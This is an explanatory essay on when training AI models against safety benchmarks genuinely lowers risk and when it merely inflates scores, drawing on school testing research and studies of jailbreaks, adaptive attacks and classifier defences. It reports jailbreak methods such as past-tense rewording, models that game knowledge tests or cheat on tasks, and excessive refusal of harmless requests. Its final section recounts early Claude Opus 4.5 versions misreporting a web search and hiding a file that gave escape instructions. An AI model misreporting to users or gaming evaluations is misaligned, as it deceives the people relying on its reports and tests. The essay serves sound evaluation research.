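# When training to pass an AI safety test reduces risk and when it games the test

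## What a safety test measures and what counts as gaming it

An AI safety test is a set of questions, tasks or staged situations used to estimate how much harm an AI model could do or help someone else do. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and outside assessors and regulators rely on the results. Developers also train their models on material that resembles the tests. This sometimes makes a model safer, but in other cases it improves the test result without reducing the risk.

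Suppose one developer trains its model on a jailbreak test, a collection of prompts that try to trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse, until the model refuses every one. Another developer has a multiple-choice test of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon, and trains its model until it gets the questions wrong. Both developers can report excellent results. The model trained on the jailbreak test has become somewhat safer, because people who copy those prompts from the internet won't get the help they want, although nobody yet knows how it would handle a new trick. The model that fails the bioweapons test may be exactly as dangerous as before. It has learned to choose wrong answers on the test, but it may still explain the same laboratory technique correctly to a user who asks an open-ended question.

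### Three types of test

The jailbreak test is a safeguard test, which measures whether a model, together with any filters around it, withholds harmful help from people who try to get it. The bioweapons test is a capability test, which measures what a model can do when testers get it to try its best and not refuse. Researchers also run behavioural tests, often called propensity tests, to find out what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, a tester might set a programming task that the model cannot finish honestly, leave it a way to cheat, and count how often it cheats.

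Developers hope for a high refusal rate on a safeguard test but a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge. Here, "gain" means any change in the direction they hope for, so a model that starts failing a bioweapons test has made a gain.

Tests also differ in how their items relate to the danger. A jailbreak test contains prompts that an attacker can use, so training a model to resist them (adversarial training) removes a small part of the danger. A multiple-choice test about viruses measures dangerous knowledge indirectly, through the model's answers. If training changes the answers but the knowledge can still be recovered (suppression), the danger remains. A behavioural test uses a staged scene to represent thousands of real ones, and a model can learn to recognise the staging.

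### Constructs and coverage

Specialists in educational and psychological testing use the term "construct" for the property a test is meant to measure. For example, resistance to people who seek harmful help is a construct, and a test's few hundred prompts are only items that sample it. Construct coverage is the share of relevant situations that a test or a set of training data samples. A jailbreak test made up only of single English messages has poor coverage of a construct that also includes long conversations, other languages and requests that an attacker splits into innocent-looking parts.

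Most safety benchmarks, the standard tests that many developers share, cover a narrow range of risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 170, or 81%, evaluate only risks that the designers had already listed, typically with fixed prompts. Another 33 are designed to find new instances of risks that researchers broadly understand. Five draw on well-documented failures from elsewhere in machine learning, such as the drop in performance on unfamiliar data, and two are designed to find risks that nobody had anticipated. Only 72 of the 210 document their blind spots. A score on a typical safety benchmark therefore covers only some of the danger even before anyone trains on the test, and a developer who wants to raise the score has a short, mostly public list of things to work on.

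The scores themselves are also some distance from harm. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks rely on a simple pass rate, and they propose multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse by the frequency of such requests in real use:

exposure per query = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

They apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The model refused 97.8% of the self-harm prompts in a benchmark and 84.8% of the sexual ones. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm requests made up 0.05% of queries and sexual requests 5.93%. The formula gives roughly one harmful answer in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (The paper reports about one in 830 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) By the same arithmetic, one extra percentage point of refusals prevents about 590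 harmful answers per million queries in the sexual category and five in the self-harm category. These figures ignore severity, and a single bad answer about self-harm may matter more than a great many about sexual content. Still, they show that equal gains in score can correspond to very unequal falls in risk, even without gaming.

### Score inflation and gaming

Score inflation is the part of a score gain that comes without a reduction in risk. *Teaching to the Test*, an article from the educators' association ASCD, gives a school example in which a vocabulary test represents a list of 500 words. Once the teacher has taught the tested words, the score no longer indicates how many of the 500 a pupil knows. To use invented numbers, suppose the test contains 20 of the words and a pupil knows 250 of the 500, for an expected score of 50%. The teacher then teaches the 20 tested words, about ten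 of which are new to the pupil. The score rises to 100%, but the pupil knows only 260 words, or 52% of the list. Two points of the 50-point gain are real and 48 are inflation.

Even the crudest preparation in this example did some good, because the pupil learned ten words. In practice, almost every gain in score combines some real improvement with some inflation.

Gaming means optimising for a score in ways that foreseeably inflate it, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The definition leaves out intent because it is hard to establish and makes no difference to the person relying on the score. If a team adds a public jailbreak test to its training data, the resulting score is uninformative whether the team wanted to improve safety or mislead a regulator.

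### The two effects of optimising against a test

Training a model to pass a safety test can change the risk the model poses, how much we can infer about that risk from the score, or both.

Training a model on the attacks in circulation is worthwhile because it stops those attacks and so reduces risk. But a perfect score on the same attacks then gives almost no information about how the model would handle others. If the developer instead trains on a broad collection of attacks that excludes the test prompts and their near copies, risk may fall just as much while the score remains useful evidence. In the bioweapons example, the developer may lose that evidence without reducing risk at all.

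Training can also make a test score more accurate without changing the risk. Suppose an automatic grader counts a response as a refusal only if it contains certain phrases, so it marks a model that refuses in other words as unsafe. If the developer teaches the model to use the expected phrases, the score rises and becomes more accurate, but the model is exactly as safe as before. Under the definition above, the gain is still entirely inflation, and the developer should not report it as an improvement. An assessor who reads "from 70% to 95%" should therefore check the 25-point gain and the 95% separately, because the gain can be misleading even when the 95% is accurate.

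Whether the developer should have trained on the test and whether the score is still evidence are therefore separate questions. People who condemn all training on tests tend to overlook the protection it can bring, while developers who defend it for that reason sometimes cite the score as if the training hadn't affected it.

### Test preparation in schools

American schools ran into the same difficulty in the 1980s, when states began to attach consequences to achievement test results. In *Measuring Up*, the education researcher Daniel Koretz separates seven kinds of test preparation: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating (quoted in Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018, *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*). Supporters of high-stakes testing hope for the first three, all of which should raise achievement.

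Reallocation moves teaching time towards the material on the test. Koretz explained in Education Week (2008) that this inflates scores even when every item on the test is worth knowing. A test, like an opinion poll, takes a small sample from a large domain, and it works as long as the sample represents the rest. When teachers focus on the tested material and neglect the rest, the sample is no longer representative. In *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, Koretz (2005) argues that alignment, which means matching tests and teaching to an official curriculum, is useful but not sufficient protection against this inflation, because a well-aligned test still omits most of the curriculum.

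Coaching means teaching strategies specific to a test, such as working by elimination on multiple-choice questions. It inflates scores if pupils do better than they would with the test-specific details changed, according to a criterion that Tes, a British education magazine, reports alongside Koretz's views. The same criterion applies almost unchanged to AI.

In *Appropriateness of Teachers' Test-Preparation Practices* (1991), W. James Popham, a specialist in educational measurement, sets out two standards that teachers could apply. The professional ethics standard rules out preparation that breaks the profession's ethical norms, including theft, lying and breaches of test security. The educational defensibility standard rules out any practice that raises scores "without simultaneously increasing student mastery of the content domain tested". Popham then judges five common practices by both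 standards. The right-hand column below adds a rough counterpart from AI training.

| Practice | Popham's verdict | Counterpart in AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling pupils on items from the test in current use | Fails both standards | Training on the test's own prompts |
| Drilling pupils on an earlier version of the test | Fails on defensibility | Training on last year's release of the same benchmark |
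| Ordinary teaching, with practice items only in the test's format | Fails on defensibility | Training refusals only on single messages like those in the test |
| Ordinary teaching, with practice items in many formats | Passes both | Training on the same harms across long conversations, languages and tools |
| Brief general instruction in how to take tests | Passes both | Teaching a model to answer in a form that graders can read |

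Popham rejects same-format practice because pupils who only ever see addition in vertical columns are less likely to be able to add when the numbers appear in a row or in a story. Their scores then overstate what they can do, even though the teacher has honestly taught them addition. But when Popham asked 172 teachers, administrators and school board members about the five practices at workshops in 1989 and 1990, a majority in every group, from 52% to 83%, considered same-format practice acceptable. Between 6% and 36% of each group even approved of practice with items copied from the test in current use.

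The comparison with AI fails at one point. A pupil who memorises the 20 tested words gains almost nothing, since no one will need those words in particular. But attackers reuse known jailbreaks, so a model that resists only the prompts in a public test has still gained some protection. Training that Popham would call cheating can therefore partly meet the first half of his defensibility standard. His verdicts are a much better guide to how much evidence the score still provides.

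### The 1991 study

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, measured the size of score inflation in a large, poor, unnamed urban school district. Until the spring of 1986, the district used a commercial multiple-choice test that the researchers call Test C. It then switched to a similar commercial test, Test B, and published each school's results. In 1990, the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools, which no longer had any reason to prepare for it.

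The scores are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national midpoint for the spring of third grade and each tenth is about one month of schooling. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 in the last year of Test C. The median fell to 3.7 when Test B replaced it, then rose to about 4.3 by 1990, so the published scores showed half a year's progress in three years. But on Test C, the median school in 1990 scored 3.83, or 3.7 after the researchers adjusted for the test's older norms. The gap between the two tests was about six months of schooling at the median school and averaged nearly eight months across schools. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C.

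Schools had been preparing for Test C in 1986, so the 4.25 was probably inflated as well, and the fall to 3.83 does not prove that pupils had become worse at mathematics. Comparing the two tests in 1990 gives the better estimate, because it covers the same schools in the same year.

The researchers had planned for some of the other possible explanations. Pupils may make less effort on a test that has no consequences, so the researchers gave some pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official one. The results came within one month or two percentile points of the official scores, so a lack of effort cannot easily explain the gap. The researchers also wrote a new test with the same content as Test B but other types of question, some open-ended, and used pupils in two other districts to put the two tests on a common scale. The district's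 pupils scored lower on the new test, by seven months, or 15 percentile points, in mathematics and by three months, or seven points, in reading. A change in the pupils' background does not account for the decline on Test C either, since average minority enrolment in the sampled schools hardly changed.

The parallel form was a fresh set of questions, and it showed almost no inflation. The gap appeared only when the questions came from another publisher or took another form. An AI developer who holds back a tenth of a benchmark's prompts, trains on the rest and reports a good score on the remaining tenth has made the parallel-form comparison, which in this district would not have revealed the inflation.

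These findings were preliminary and came from one grade in one district. The reading results were inconsistent, since the median school did no worse on Test C than on Test B in 1990. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a later critique of the claim that high stakes cause inflation, calls the evidence for it "less than abundant" and complains that others cannot check this central study because the district and tests are unidentified. The complaint is fair, but the district was kept anonymous for a reason. Another district had withdrawn weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified. Part of any gap between two tests may also reflect differences in content, since no two tests cover quite the same material. The purpose-built test and its common scale address this problem better than the comparison with Test C does, and they support the same conclusion. The study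 is good evidence that inflation of this size can occur, but it doesn't show how common it is.

In *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) argue that the traditional ways of validating a test are inadequate for validating gains on it when the stakes are high. Evidence that a test worked well before anyone had a reason to prepare for it does not show whether a later rise in scores is real.

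### A model of effort and scores

In computer science, research on strategic classification studies how people and businesses respond to the algorithms that banks, employers and search engines use to rate them. Much of the early work treated every response as manipulation. Kleinberg and Raghavan object that the evaluator should want some of these responses, such as a student studying for an exam.

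In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several activities. Effort produces features, such as an exam score, and the evaluator sees the features but not the effort. The evaluator picks a rule that turns features into a grade, and the agent then divides its effort to get the highest grade. They ask when a rule can make the agent choose the activity the evaluator wants.

The paper's example is a class with an exam and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each score. An hour of cheating on the exam adds 3 points to the exam score only, and an hour of copying homework from the internet adds 3 points to the homework score only. Suppose the student has 12 hours, a figure the paper leaves open. If only the exam counts, cheating earns 36 points and studying earns 24, so the student cheats. If both scores count equally, studying earns 24 points on each, or 48 in total,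 while any mix of cheating and copying earns 36. The student therefore studies, even though studying raises each score more slowly than cheating or copying does.

If cheating and copying become easier, earning 5 points an hour each, the student can match the 24 points on each score with 4.8 hours of cheating and 4.8 of copying, and use the remaining 2.4 hours to score higher still. No weighting of the two scores can then make study the better choice. The general condition depends on how much undesirable effort it takes to replace one hour of study without lowering any feature. At the original rates, it takes 2/3 of an hour of cheating plus 2/3 of copying, or 4/3 of an hour, which is longer than studying. At the new rates, it takes 2/5 plus 2/5, or 4/5 of an hour. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever the replacement takes less than an hour, no reasonable rule can induce study, where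 "reasonable" means that better features never lower the grade. When no replacement is that quick, a simple weighted sum of the features is enough to induce study.

For safety tests, studying corresponds to training a model to resist harmful requests in general, and cheating corresponds to training it on the prompts of one particular test. Cheating on a single test with public prompts takes very little effort. Cheating on several different kinds of test takes more, because the developer must repeat the narrow training for each one, while general training helps with all of them. This model of studying and cheating also predicts that adding tests will not help if narrow training takes so little effort that a developer can do it separately for every test and still save effort. That is a real possibility when prompts are fixed and public and training is automated.

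The model assumes that the evaluator knows how much each activity contributes to each feature, but an AI regulator generally does not. It also assumes that the agent understands the rule and always wants a higher score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the assumptions about the agent. Its agents may misunderstand the rule or how the features depend on one another, and they aim only to pass with a reasonably high probability. They are more like a developer who needs to get below a risk threshold before a release date.

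### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that studying is the valuable activity. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, ask how an evaluator would find that out. Their example is a company that hires programmers and gives credit for contributions to open-source software, which leads applicants to contribute more. The applicants become better programmers if contributing builds skill, but not if skilled programmers simply tend to contribute more. Past data may show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

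They define the improvement that a rule brings about as the average value of the true quality after people have responded to the rule, minus its average value before. In symbols,

I(f) = E[Y after responding to f] − E[Y]

where f is the rule and Y is the quality that the evaluator cares about. If I(f) is above zero, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise it encourages gaming. This is the causal effect of being exposed to the rule, the same sort of quantity that a medical trial estimates for a drug.

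The main theorem of Miller and colleagues implies that anyone who can reliably design rules that produce improvement can also discover the direction of causation, which observational data alone generally cannot settle. The argument assumes a procedure that, given any set of features and costs, either returns a rule that produces improvement or reports that none exists. Suppose two variables are known to be causally connected, but the direction is unknown. The procedure is run with the second variable as the quality of interest and the first as the only one people can alter. If it returns a rule, altering the first must change the second, so the first is a cause. If it reports that no rule exists, the second causes the first. Running the procedure once for each connection recovers all the directions in the network, assuming that changing a cause can always improve its effect. Miller and colleagues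 add that the task is still possible, because experiments can reveal causal directions, but that an evaluator who skips the causal question is unlikely to succeed.

The two developers' training differs in how it affects the danger. Training a model to resist a circulating attack directly prevents some harm. Training it to give wrong answers on a knowledge test may not remove the knowledge, because wrong answers are an effect of ignorance and don't cause it.

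Tests that measure only a symptom don't always invite gaming. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which the rule depends only on a symptom but people still improve, because changing the symptom together with its cause is easier than changing the symptom alone. A knowledge test could work the same way if removing the knowledge were the easiest way to fail it. Whether it is depends on the available training methods and has to be determined by experiment.

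### Whether everything is a proxy

An obvious objection is that no developer can train a model on safety itself. Every method uses a stand-in, such as human raters' preferences, another model's verdicts or a file of known attacks. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats optimising for benchmarks and optimising for training rewards as related forms of one problem, in which pressure on a stand-in exposes its mismatch with the target. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If it applies to all safety training, then a developer who trains on a jailbreak test is doing what every developer does, and "gaming" is only a pejorative term for it. The school literature also gives the objection some support, since there are no sharp lines between sound instruction, familiarisation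 and coaching, and many preparation courses contain some of each.

The premise is right, but the conclusion does not follow, because scores can be inflated by very different amounts. In the vocabulary example, 48 of the 50 points were inflated. If the teacher had spent the term on all 500 words, only two or three might have been. Both ways of teaching target the same test, but a parent would have good reason to care which one the teacher used. The difference matters even though no sharp boundary separates the two cases, just as none separates a small debt from a large one.

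The definition from Miller and colleagues needs an adjustment here. It counts any gain above zero as improvement, so the teacher who taught 20 words produced improvement, because the pupil did learn ten. An assessor needs to compare the improvement with the rise in score. Their framework supplies the improvement, and the test supplies the rise in score. On a common scale, the inflation is the amount by which the rise in score exceeds the improvement.

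AI developers are better placed to estimate score inflation than schools are, because they can compare the same model with and without the training, whereas a pupil cannot sit an exam both with and without a year of coaching. A developer can keep a copy of the model from before the training, give both versions a second test that measures the same construct but resembles nothing in the training data, and see how much of the gain remains (though this transfer is itself difficult to calculate). But the second test is also only an indirect measure of the construct. If it is too similar to the first, it will share the inflation, as the parallel form of Test B did, and the estimate will be too low. If it measures something rather different, some of the apparent inflation will be a real difference between the tests. Where the 210 benchmarks in the review by Yu and colleagues mostly sample the same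 known risks, agreement among several of them is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent tests would be.

Gaming is also a matter of degree because it depends on what is foreseeable, and the threshold changes as people learn. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) describes a model that refuses a harmful request in one wording and complies after a minor change to it. This might have surprised a developer who trained on a single wording in the early days of chatbots, but a developer who does so now, and publishes the score without trying other wordings, has good reason to expect it.

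## Judging training against safeguard tests

Because people reuse known jailbreaks, training a model to resist them gives some protection even if the model learns nothing about other attacks. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tried a set of published attack strings on two OpenAI models. The strings worked on 47% of harmful requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo but on only 1% with the later GPT-4o. The researchers take this as a sign that developers can patch known attacks from one model to the next. But when they put harmful requests in the past tense, GPT-4o complied with 65% of them within 20 attempts, according to the same automated grader.

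Blocking one known attack is especially valuable when that attack can reach many people. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in something an AI agent reads while working for a user, such as a web page or an email. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, a single injection on a public page can compromise any agent that reads the page, so the attacker does not have to choose a victim.

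### How adversarial training works

Developers can apply adversarial training to the model itself, so that it learns to refuse, or to a classifier, a separate model that reads the conversation and blocks harmful exchanges. The procedure is similar in both cases:

1. The developer collects attacks that succeed. They come from public collections, from monitoring of real use, or from red teamers, people who attack the system at the developer's request.
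2. A language model writes many variants of each attack, changing the wording, the language or the harmful request.
3. The developer trains the model or classifier on these attacks, mixed with harmless conversations so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.
4. If the developer is training a classifier, it also sets a threshold, the level of suspicion at which the classifier blocks an exchange. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless requests.
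5. The developer retests the system on new attacks and new harmless requests.
6. When further attacks get through, the developer adds them to the collection and repeats the process.

Training data can start from a list of topics instead of collected attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained one classifier for users' prompts and another for the model's answers. The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A "helpful-only" model, trained without refusals, then wrote queries across the whole list, with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translated and paraphrased this material and combined it with known jailbreak techniques. They also had a language model generate further attacks from descriptions of those techniques. This method covers harmful topics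 systematically, including topics for which nobody has collected an attack, but its coverage of attack techniques still depends on what people have already thought of.

Another choice is whether the attacks stay fixed during training. If θ stands for the model's parameters and L(θ, a) for how badly the model does against attack a, the two approaches are:

fixed attacks: choose θ to minimise the average of L(θ, a) over a stored list

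robust optimisation: choose θ to minimise the largest L(θ, a) over a whole family of attacks

Under robust optimisation, the developer repeats the search for the most damaging attack each time the model changes, so the model cannot do well by learning to recognise a fixed list of attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, report that in image recognition only robust optimisation has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the family of attacks that the search covered. The method is harder to apply to language models, because the number of possible prompts is vast and a small change in wording can change a model's response unpredictably.

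### Evidence that resistance transfers

Training on a few examples of an attack can protect a system against many versions of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) simulated a developer who discovers a new jailbreak in use and has to block it quickly. They gave a language model as few as one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, had it generate 1,000 variants per strategy, and used these to retrain a classifier that screens users' prompts. They then tested the classifier on new attacks that used the same strategies and on modified versions of the strategies that it had never seen, all with new harmful requests. Averaged over three target models, the attacks' success rate fell by 99.6% on the trained strategies and by 93.6% on the modified versions.

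The generated variants accounted for much of this. Without them, about 12% of attacks across both test sets still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when the classifier trained on the full 1,000 per strategy.

Peng and colleagues also tested a defence that used a language model to write text-matching rules. It was one of the strongest against the trained strategies, with a reduction of more than 15-fold after one example of each, but it lost much more of its effectiveness on the modified versions than the retrained classifier did. A defence can therefore score well on trained attacks while recognising little beyond their surface form.

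All the modified versions belonged to the six families in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on six families helps against a seventh. Sharma and colleagues' work on constitutional classifiers comes closer to answering that. They assembled 5,681 jailbreak attempts from techniques and text transformations kept out of the training data. Some were new, and others were designed to get past classifiers. The system with classifiers blocked over 95% of the attempts, while the same model without them blocked 14%. Resistance generally improved as the researchers added more kinds of transformation to the training data, which suggests that the variety of training attacks explains some of the resistance to unseen ones.

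The 95% may slightly overstate how well the safeguard works. The researchers chose the blocking thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible in their own jailbreak dataset, which includes these 5,681. They also designed both the training attacks and the test attacks. The held-out attempts fall somewhere between the 1991 school study's parallel form, which showed almost no inflation, and the other publisher's test, which showed a great deal.

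Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. About 183 of them were active, and participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No submission got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. This is strong evidence that the prototype resisted universal jailbreaks, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot service. The later version, with the 95% result, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but it was evaluated with automated tests, not a new round of human attackers.

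A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two classes of attack that got past the 2025 design. One class disguised the model's answers, even though the 2025 training had included attempts to do this. The old system judged answers separately from questions, so it could miss harm that was apparent only when the two were read together. The researchers replaced it with a classifier that reads each answer in the context of the whole conversation. They reused their existing input classifier, with no special training. Training the old answer classifier on more examples of the new attacks might have helped little, because it did not have access to the questions.

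Human red teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old design over 695,000 queries and two in the new one over 226,000. A weakness counted as serious if one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red teamers found less than half as many per query in the new design, but the counts are small. If the two designs were equally weak, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Attacks that got answers to all eight questions also took longer to find on the new design. The four on the old design took 27 hours each on average, while the only one on the new design took 100 hours.

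The final system added more components, mainly to reduce cost. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, nobody found an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. In a trial run, the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

Attackers who evade a filter may also get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasive attacks to a test of difficult science questions and found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The filter therefore reduced the risk from these attacks somewhat, even though they got past it. But the difference between the two figures suggests that attackers could find methods that lower accuracy less.

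### Evidence that resistance fails to transfer

The past-tense experiment is a clear case of training that failed to transfer, although the models it covered are now old. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests, had a language model rewrite each in the past tense up to 20 times, and counted an attack as successful if any version got a harmful answer. With GPT-4 as the grader, the success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%. Repeated attempts explain only part of the increase, because the first rewording alone succeeded 57% of the time. The rate rose from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 0% to 27% on Llama-3 8B, and from 23% to 98% on R2D2, a model whose developers had used adversarial training against one automated attack.

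Refusal training tends to carry over to other languages, yet here it failed to carry over to another tense of the same language, even though a translation looks like the bigger change to a human reader. Assessors therefore have to test whether training carries over, because they can't predict it from how different two prompts look.

The past-tense attack was the same for every model, whereas Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, studied adaptive attackers, who change their methods to suit a particular defence. They attacked 12 published defences with automated search, reinforcement learning and other methods, and also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The originally published results for most of the defences showed attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against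 most of them.

Three of the 12 defences relied on training against existing attacks. One, designed to resist prompt injection, let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark and 96% of the adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded every time against the other two. Four more defences were filters. Developers had trained three on harmless prompts mixed with known attacks, and the fourth was a proprietary Google product. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against the Google filter and two of the others, and 71% of the time against the remaining filter. In the scenarios where the team compared automated search with people, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the people collectively succeeded 100% of the time.

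The 2% figure accurately measured how the defence handled the benchmark's attacks, but it was almost useless for predicting how the defence would handle an attacker who had studied it.

### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, and in some cases gave the attacker feedback such as the filter's confidence score. They tested whether each defence could be broken and deliberately did not measure the effort required. They usually counted each harmful request or hijacked task separately, whereas the Anthropic teams looked for one method that worked on nearly all their questions. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers were not among the 12 defences.

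The classifiers made a universal jailbreak hard to find, which stops people with little time or skill. Nasr and colleagues showed that a determined attacker could overcome defences that looked nearly perfect when tested on fixed attacks. Whether an assessor should give more weight to the effort an attack takes or to the worst case depends on who is likely to attack and how much harm one success could do.

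Adaptive tests can also reveal real progress. Anthropic used an outside company's adaptive attack tool to test Claude Opus 4.5 against prompt injection in coding tasks. With extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering, the attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. For the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17.7% and 70.0%. The newer model was much more resistant by either measure, but the attack success rate with 200 attempts was still more than 30 times the rate with one, so a report that gives only the single-attempt figure leaves out the risk from attackers who keep trying.

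In tasks where the model operated a computer, the same tool never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, even after 200 attempts. Anthropic concluded that it needed stronger attacks. The published 200-attempt percentages for these tasks are all multiples of one fourteenth, so the test may have contained as few as 14 scenarios.

Adaptive attacks lose their value as evidence if developers train on them and then reuse them as a test, because the prompts from a search are a fixed list once the search ends. Nasr and colleagues therefore advise against treating their attacks as a target for defences. Developers can train on the prompts, but they need to run a new search against the retrained model to find out whether it has become harder to attack.

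### When the gain is genuine

Training on a set of attacks reduces risk directly only if people who would do harm use those attacks. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model: 900 copy a published jailbreak and give up if it fails, and 100 keep trying until something works. Training on the published jailbreaks stops the 900. If anyone could carry out the harm once the model complied, as with a simple scam, the training removes about 90% of the risk. If only the 100 have the skill and persistence to carry it out, as might be true of a complex weapon, the training removes almost none.

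The threat also determines whether a developer can safely wait for attacks and then train on them. Peng and colleagues argue that this approach works better when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the developer then has time to respond. It may be inadequate when a single answer could cause serious damage. It also works better if most people who find jailbreaks are well-intentioned and use methods similar to those of malicious attackers, since the developer can then learn about a method before someone uses it to do harm.

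The second condition is that attacks from untrained families also fail, because persistent attackers will look for something outside the training data. New versions of the trained attacks are a weaker check, as the work on rapid response shows. A developer who trains on six families needs results on a seventh to claim wider resistance. If attacks from the seventh succeed as often as they did before training, the higher score is no reason to expect resistance beyond the first six.

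For a gain to be genuine, the model must also still answer harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on every jailbreak test.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this drawback when they tried to fix the past-tense weakness. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 50 harmful requests reworded in the past tense, mixing the refusals with ordinary conversations in different proportions. They tested each resulting model on another 50 harmful requests in the past tense and on 100 borderline requests, which were harmless but concerned the same topics.

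| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attacks that succeeded | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The attack was easy to stop once the training data included it. The models trained on 5% and 30% refusals both scored perfectly against the attack, but the second refused nearly three times as many harmless requests. The attack results alone would not show this difference. The harmless requests were difficult borderline cases, so the refusal rate in everyday conversations would be much lower. The researchers also expected more training data to improve the trade-off.

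A model that refuses everything really is harder to misuse, so excessive refusal is not score inflation as defined earlier. But it harms people with innocent requests, and a jailbreak score does not measure that harm. It can also make the reduction in risk temporary. Anthropic's prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, and no company could sell a chatbot that did that, so Anthropic had to change the system before releasing it. Evidence about the stricter version does not automatically apply to its replacement.

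An average refusal rate can also hide a much higher rate for a small group. The 0.38-percentage-point increase that Sharma and colleagues measured would mean 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations. They found that the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, as expected for a classifier that screens for chemical weapons. Chemistry students and laboratory workers would therefore be refused more often than the average user.

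Comparing how many attacks two versions of a defence stop is fairer when both refuse the same share of harmless requests. Peng and colleagues adjusted their retrained classifier's threshold to match the original system's refusal rate, so the drop in successful attacks couldn't come simply from a more cautious setting. But they took their harmless training examples and test questions from the same public collection of conversations, and they acknowledge that the low refusal rate is probably due in part to a better fit to that collection. A developer that trains on material similar to the test can make the refusal rate look better than it would be on other requests, just as it can inflate the attack score.

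### A side effect in Claude Opus 4.5

Safeguard training can also worsen behaviour that neither attack tests nor refusal tests measure. While training Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran automated audits in which another AI model played the user and simulated the results of software tools. In two of these audits, early versions of Opus 4.5 left out important information they had read.

In the first case, the model searched the web for news about interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. The auditor returned invented reports that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team amid a scandal. The user could not see the search results. The model ignored the reports, wrote a cheerful summary of progress in the field from what it already knew, and presented it as what the search had found. In the second case, a formatting error by the auditor gave the model two versions of the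 same file, one with ordinary advice about using the computer and one with instructions for escaping containment and avoiding retraining. The model told the user only about the ordinary version.

Anthropic thinks that training against prompt injection probably caused both omissions. Some of its training tasks had taught the model to ignore malformed or suspicious tool outputs, and the invented news and the garbled file would both have looked suspicious. The model was right to suspect the news reports, which were fake, but wrong to mislead the user about what the search had returned.

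The researchers examined patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts. During the fake search, they found activity associated with prompt injections, with ignoring them, with "holding back one's true thoughts", and with fake explanations. In a random sample of transcripts from the model's training, they found other cases in which it silently ignored an injected instruction while the pattern for holding back was active. They also had the model write commentaries on the first conversation as if it were an outside analyst. In 12 of 30 commentaries, the model wrote that the omission could count as uncooperative or deceptive.

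This evidence makes Anthropic's explanation plausible but does not prove it. Researchers label a pattern, for example as "holding back one's true thoughts", by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, and the label may fit a new case imperfectly. Comparing the model with a copy trained without the prompt-injection tasks would test the explanation more directly. Anthropic saw no sign that the training had led to broader deception, and neither omission occurred in the final model or in extended thinking mode. Still, Anthropic considered it undesirable for the model to treat ignoring an injection as concealment from the user, and called for more research into how to train against such attacks.

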